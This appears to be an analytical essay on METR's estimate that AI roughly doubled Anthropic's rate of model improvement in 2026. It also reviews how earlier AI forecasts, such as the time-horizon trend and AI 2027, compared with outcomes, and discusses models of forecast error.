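METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. They also saw benchmark scores for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

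The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adapts Epoch AI's code and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale.

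METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The simplest way to write such a comparison is a line with one bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t0)

Here t is the date, t0 is October 2025, b is the earlier rate of growth and b + c is the recent one. The acceleration is (b + c)/b, which METR estimated at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The recent rate is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the earlier one was about 15. If each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed number of points, doubling the rate of growth halves the horizon's doubling time.

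METR's overall estimate of about twofold also draws on the interviews and unpublished data. It compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3-fold or threefold.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI. AI mostly helps by assisting human researchers. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers told METR that they saw early signs of this. According to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost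 none earlier in the year.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

METR had to rule out other causes of the bend, the most obvious being compute. Steady exponential growth in training compute can produce a straight line on an index like this, so compute would explain the bend only if it had started to grow faster. METR is confident that it didn't. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that these can't explain why it has lasted.

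METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, so it is least inclined to credit AI for the start of the acceleration, even though the timing seems to support AI as the cause. The acceleration began at about the time that Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

The size of the bend depends on which models go into the fit and whether the line may jump as well as bend:

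| Analysis | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9× |
| Anthropic's estimate when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7× |
| A jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63× |
| A jump from a larger training run (Ord) | 1.4× |
| Models from all developers (METR) | 1.4× |
| METR's range across its alternative analyses | 1.1× to 2.9× |

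Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Toby Ord objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection. By Ord's figure, the underlying rate would be about 21 points a year, and a jump of about 8 points would account for the rest of the last year's progress. Such a jump needn't conflict with METR's finding about compute, since a company can use a larger share of a steadily growing supply to train one model.

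It is hard to distinguish a jump from a lasting change of slope because there are few models from after the jump. Over four months, a rate of 29 points a year adds only about 5 points more than a rate of 15. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and scores that differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, and takes them to be versions of the same underlying models. The third may be another Mythos-sized model. That leaves very little independent evidence about the new slope. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, and dprkay's version also keeps some acceleration. On the published scores alone, "1.4 to 1.9 times as fast" is a fairer summary than "twice as fast".

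AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR reached its conclusion mainly for reasons that Anthropic had redacted, not because of the scores. That is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders still can't examine those reasons.

Catching up is the alternative that I find hardest to dismiss.

 
nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that growth in the best ECI score roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that OpenAI's models were responsible. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth roughly doubled too. Each company has therefore sped up once. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were too weak then, so Anthropic's may simply be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later.

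If this is right, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new rate, and progress in the industry's best models should not accelerate a second time. Public data fit this fairly well, since METR's latest doubling time for task horizons is close to the one it found for 2024 and 2025 models. But METR measured those horizons on released models, and a trend fitted over a long period shows only part of a recent change.

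Some evidence points the other way. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. A one-off gain wouldn't produce such a rise. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

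METR says it might be overestimating the acceleration if the base period was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate before October 2025 was a third higher than the measured one, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to 1.4. METR's lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Higher spending is harder to separate from AI as a cause. METR's finding about compute concerns training, but Anthropic also pays for experiments and for running agents. If its researchers get more done because each runs many more agents, the acceleration comes from both AI and spending, and would last only while Anthropic could afford the agents. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year is an average and doesn't show whether spending on agents grew faster after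 October 2025. METR saw those figures, but they aren't public.

The index may also exaggerate progress on ordinary work, because it favours tasks whose results are easy to check. OpenAI's task success rates suggest that progress on real work is uneven. But an index can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that mathematics scores have barely accelerated even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

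METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, since its view changed several times as it learned more. The finding is compatible with a slowdown in compute from 2027 or 2028, because most of that slowdown would come after those 12 months.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, one doubling of the rate is poor evidence that more will follow. For more doublings to follow, each improvement in the models has to raise research effort enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the published data don't show whether it does.

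### What readers have to take on trust

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

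Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. The argument is reasonable, but withholding this information also protects Anthropic's commercial interests.

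Readers can see that Anthropic's scores have risen faster, though they can dispute how much faster. They have to rely on METR for the 80% share due to AI, the finding about training compute and the absence of bottlenecks. Even with the private data, METR's team disagreed, and most but not all of them support the twofold estimate.

There are some reasons to trust that view. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free tokens. thezvi writes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and so changed their minds because of the private evidence. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Bot Mutiny also reports that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

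An earlier disagreement shows how much private data can matter. Anthropic's policy threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of this statement, in which Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded a factor of two. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

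METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July was low, but found that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, a later filing said that Anthropic had met it.

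### Staff polls and lines of code

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR does. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't translate into an equal gain for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

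In Davidson's formula for research output from compute and labour, 12 times as much labour with unchanged compute speeds up research 1.8-fold if ρ is −1 and threefold if ρ is −0.2. With six times as much labour, the speed-ups are 1.7-fold and 2.3-fold respectively. Even a correct poll would therefore leave the company's speed-up uncertain, and a twofold error in the poll would matter less than the choice of ρ.

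There is little reason to think the polls are correct. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and criticised its small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. People also misjudge their own gains from AI. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Better measurements are hard to get. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that in their later trial they could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. They had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part.

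Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would improve a program by the same amount. The agent would improve it more than the researchers on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one. This measure doesn't depend on opinions about productivity.

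METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people had already made training 33 times as fast. It put the human cost of each 1% gain at about $2,500, which is its estimate of 16 hours' labour at $150 an hour, rounded up. The horizon is then the budget B that solves

G(B) = B/2,500,

where G(B) is the agent's percentage gain after spending B dollars on tokens and experiments. METR left out people's spending on chips, which two leading contestants put at only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records. One of them said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck.

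Six models then tried to improve the record of March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. METR reran the solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and a lucky run can look like progress. The reruns showed no improvement from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

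The two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%, roughly as much as one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas but described most of the changes as fiddling with settings. Some changes were too closely fitted to the contest's target to be useful elsewhere.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

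| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' gains are small, levelling off between 1% and 1.5%, so at the two higher prices the horizon is roughly that gain multiplied by the human price. The gain is a more stable result than the horizon.

METR does not appear to have published expenditure horizons for newer models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, which covered the July results, noted that the newest generation could produce different results. Companies have since released stronger models, and Anthropic's researchers have been using unreleased ones, so the July test provides little evidence of what agents could do alone by October.

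This modest result is compatible with a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. One reason is that METR tested older models. Another is that it tested agents working alone, while Anthropic's gains come mainly from people working with AI. If a team spends 60% of its time on coding, analysis and running experiments, and agents make that part six times as fast, the whole job takes half as long, even if the agents contribute no good research ideas.

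Improvements to the speedrun are also unusually hard to find, because contestants had already worked on the program for almost two years and at least one earlier record came from an AI. A company's research includes newer areas where simple ideas may still bring large gains. METR points out that the speedrun covers only pretraining, which is one part of AI research. Anthropic's index rises with any improvement in a finished model, including those from better data and reinforcement learning.

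## How earlier extrapolations turned out

People have been seriously extrapolating AI trends for only a few years, and Sarma and colleagues list the small number of forecasts that have come due among the field's main weaknesses. Nobody can score a forecast for the 2040s yet, but we can see how such forecasts change. In the researcher survey they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey from one year before. Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are easier to judge, and they missed in both directions.

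### METR's projection of March 2025

When METR first published its trend in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour. METR projected that models would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). That now looks too late. The horizon was 27 hours in November 2026, and even if growth slowed back to one doubling every seven months, it would reach one month in mid-2028.

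The same trend also implies a horizon for November 2026, 20 months after publication. The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's fit to models since 2019 | 7 hours |
| 4.7 months | METR's fit to the 2024 models alone | 19 hours |
| 4 months | A round figure for the recent pace | 32 hours |
| 3 months | The pace in 2024, as Infobae reported it | 102 hours |
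| | METR's measurement | up to 27 hours |

The forecast based on the long-run trend was too low by almost two doublings. Growth actually averaged one doubling every 4.2 months, so the recent trend was much more accurate, although a forecast using its three-month doubling time would have been nearly four times too high.

METR changed its tasks twice in those 20 months, which makes the comparison less exact. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the first change alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the changes inflated the newest horizon by that much, the comparable figure would be about 17 hours. The seven-month forecast would still be less than half of that, but the 4.7-month forecast would be closer than the four-month one.

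### How much history to fit

Fitting a trend to a long record averages out chance variation between individual models, but it includes years when progress may have had different causes. A fit to recent data picks up a change of pace sooner but is more likely to mistake noise for one. Kwa and colleagues put little weight on their fit to recent data, which was reasonable in early 2025. The short fit did well once, but this is weak evidence for always using short fits, because one of the two trend lines, slow or fast, was bound to come closer to later results.

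Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran a more formal test of the horizon trend in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a paper on whether coding agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it. They fitted a line to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 only and compared it with later models. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.8 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the 129-day doubling time they found for all models since 2023.

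Extrapolating from the two years just before the forecast would also have underestimated later growth. The horizon doubled only about once every six months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A forecaster had to leave out 2023 to get the later pace right, and in early 2025 there was no strong reason to do so.

The eight misses out of eight aren't independent results, because if a line is too shallow, every later model will be above it. The test shows that growth sped up once, probably because of reasoning training. Malo and colleagues warn that the choice of models and tasks may have affected the result. The test has one advantage over the comparison with METR's first projection, in that all its horizons come from the same version of the task suite.

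Their own forecast from the faster trend puts a 40-hour horizon around December 2026, which implies roughly 35 hours in November 2026. METR's 27 hours is a little below that. The slower long-run trend reaches 40 hours in November 2027.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that events should turn out slower about four times in five. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had later dates.

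In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At a pace of 50%, events would take twice as long as in the scenario. The estimate depends on how the predictions are weighted, because seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on track. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

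An outside tally of the AI 2027 scenario, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), rates 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. The other 22 are rated "emerging" or not yet testable.

Some of the predictions for 2026 can now be compared with later figures:

| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
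| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | $65 billion (Anthropic, August) |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI, end of 2026 | 1.9× | about 2× overall at Anthropic, mostly from AI |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 120 hours | about 5 hours in November |

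The last row shows the largest miss. The forecasters themselves read the 120 hours, or three work-weeks, from a central path through their 2025 model. The 5 hours is converted from METR's 27 hours at 50% success. The 24-fold gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

But when the forecasters graded this path in February, it looked accurate, with the 80% horizon growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace. The path was superexponential, so its early part resembled an ordinary exponential and the steep part was still to come. To get from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 to 120 hours by December 2026, the horizon had to double about every two months. The close match in the first year was therefore weak evidence that the forecast would hold in the second.

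It is also unclear which forecast path to grade. The forecasters' first published chart contained an error that made growth too fast, and actual progress was only 0.66 times the pace it showed. Their newer model includes a path that matches the scenario's speed and reaches task lengths of about a year by the end of 2026. Naam compares the original scenario with work inside OpenAI and Google and finds its task lengths more than 100 times too long.

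The scenario instead underestimated how much AI would speed up research by now, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. According to thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the forecasters calculate that this estimate puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario assumed much longer task horizons by the time AI sped up research this much, so either AI limited to short tasks helps researchers more than expected or METR's estimate is too high.

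The authors have revised their dates in both directions. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought his median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributes part of the change to shorter estimates of the current doubling time, which fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

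On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another revision, after METR's report on Anthropic. All the forecasters now expected an AI that surpasses human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, which for Lifland was about three years earlier than before. Kokotajlo's dates had moved two years later and then back again. Swings of this size suggest that each new set of results has had a large effect on the forecast date.

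### Forecasts made for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours. After METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

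Cotra's original January forecast was better than the second. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the January median, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to only a little over 30 hours by the end of December. Cotra knew that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, but pointed out that the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each. METR's harder tasks may not match the kind Cotra had in mind, so the second forecast is difficult to score exactly.

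Other forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. A Redwood Research author wrote that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 performed well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 exceeded even the author's revised expectations. Ge and colleagues published a fitted curve in the month Opus 4.6 was released, and its ceiling was already too low.

A forecast from early 2026 predicted that horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. METR's fitted doubling time of 3.6 months is strong evidence against it, but another comparison gives a rate closer to the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and a horizon of 27 hours a year later implies a doubling every five months. METR's rate deserves more weight because this comparison joins two different task suites. The forecast looks wrong for 2026, but it still has a year to run.

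If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were too low. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times, with 1.3 at the low end. By that estimate, the AI Futures Project was also wrong to lower its estimates of early speed-ups in December 2025.

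Forecasts of narrower milestones did fairly well. In January, Cotra had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra gave each easier task about an 80% chance of being done by the end of 2026 and each harder one about 20%, which implies that four easier tasks and one harder one would be done on average. Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by mid-August AI had done or probably done three of the easier tasks, including getting a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also arguably done one harder task, producing research worthy of a top mathematics journal.

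Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was far ahead of the forecast, but no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

Revenue forecasts have been too low more often than benchmark forecasts. In a survey of predictions for 2025, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model scored 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by half. When revenue grows this fast, how a forecast is rated depends heavily on when it is checked. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 sketch of about $100 billion in yearly AI revenue to be well above actual revenue, which it put at $60 billion on the most generous estimate, from March. By August, OpenAI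 and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year.

### How forecast errors grow

A handful of AI forecasts can't show how large an error to expect. Other technologies have longer records. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied 53 of them and treated the logarithm of each technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

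The drift μ is the average change per year, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock is permanent in this model, so after an unusually good year the forecast starts from the new level and doesn't expect a return to the old line. If the forecaster estimates μ from m years of data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true drift. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. A longer record shrinks only the second term. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts made from past data against what followed. Once they allowed for the tendency of successive shocks to go in the same direction, the errors grew much as the model predicts. A run of surprises like Redwood Research's is normal in such data.

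Applying the formula to time horizons requires a value for K. Growth has ranged from about 1.7 doublings a year on the long-run trend to 3.3 on the latest, so half the difference, 0.8 doublings, is a plausible guess. The table gives the resulting standard error as a factor by which the forecast could be too high or too low:

| Years ahead | 2-year record | 7-year record | 50-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
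| 1 | 2.0× | 1.8× | 1.7× |
| 3 | 4.6× | 3.2× | 2.7× |
| 5 | 10× | 5.1× | 3.7× |
| 10 | 73× | 15× | 6.8× |

METR's record covers about seven years. A standard error of 3.2-fold on a three-year forecast is 1.7 doublings, which shifts a date by six months at the latest doubling time and by a year at the old one. The record is of little use for predicting a level ten years ahead. Data from the last two years alone supports a reasonable forecast for 2027 but almost none for 2036.

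By the same formula, METR's 2025 projection was off by about 1.6 standard errors, a large but not extraordinary miss. However, that value of K already reflects the speed-up, and a forecaster in early 2025 would probably have chosen a smaller one. The formula also assumes that the drift never changes, so a lasting slowdown in compute would add to these errors.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which costs fall at a predictable rate as production scales up (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

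Wright's law and Moore's law predicted costs about equally well because production usually grew exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to X^(−w), where X is cumulative production. If X grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. The two rules give different forecasts only once the growth rate of production changes.

AI has a similar ambiguity because compute has grown exponentially throughout METR's record, so trends in time and in compute fit the past about equally well. If a forecast based on dates succeeds, that is therefore no evidence that progress would keep its pace if compute growth slowed. Second Thoughts adds that wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than transistors or solar panels, and that AI may likewise improve at different rates on different kinds of work.

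### Moore's law

Moore's law lasted for decades partly because companies planned their investment around it. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps that set out how small components should be by a given year and what tools and materials that would require. A company that invested too little to keep up could expect to fall behind its rivals.

Keeping up with Moore's law took more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density had come to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the company's doubling time was closer to two and a half years than two. Over ten years, that change cuts growth from 32-fold to 16-fold. The industry published its last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors in 2016.

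METR's chart has begun to influence investment too. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing for the longest horizon, and hundreds of billions of dollars going into chips and data centres in the hope that the curve will continue. That money makes continued growth more likely. The competition also gives developers a reason to train for METR's kind of task, which could inflate their results. Moore's law never had this problem, because the only way to raise a chip's component count is to fit more components on it.

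The effort behind the two trends has grown at very different rates. The number of researchers rose 18-fold in just over 40 years, or about 7% a year, which an industry can sustain for a long time. The largest builders of AI data centres have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 14.
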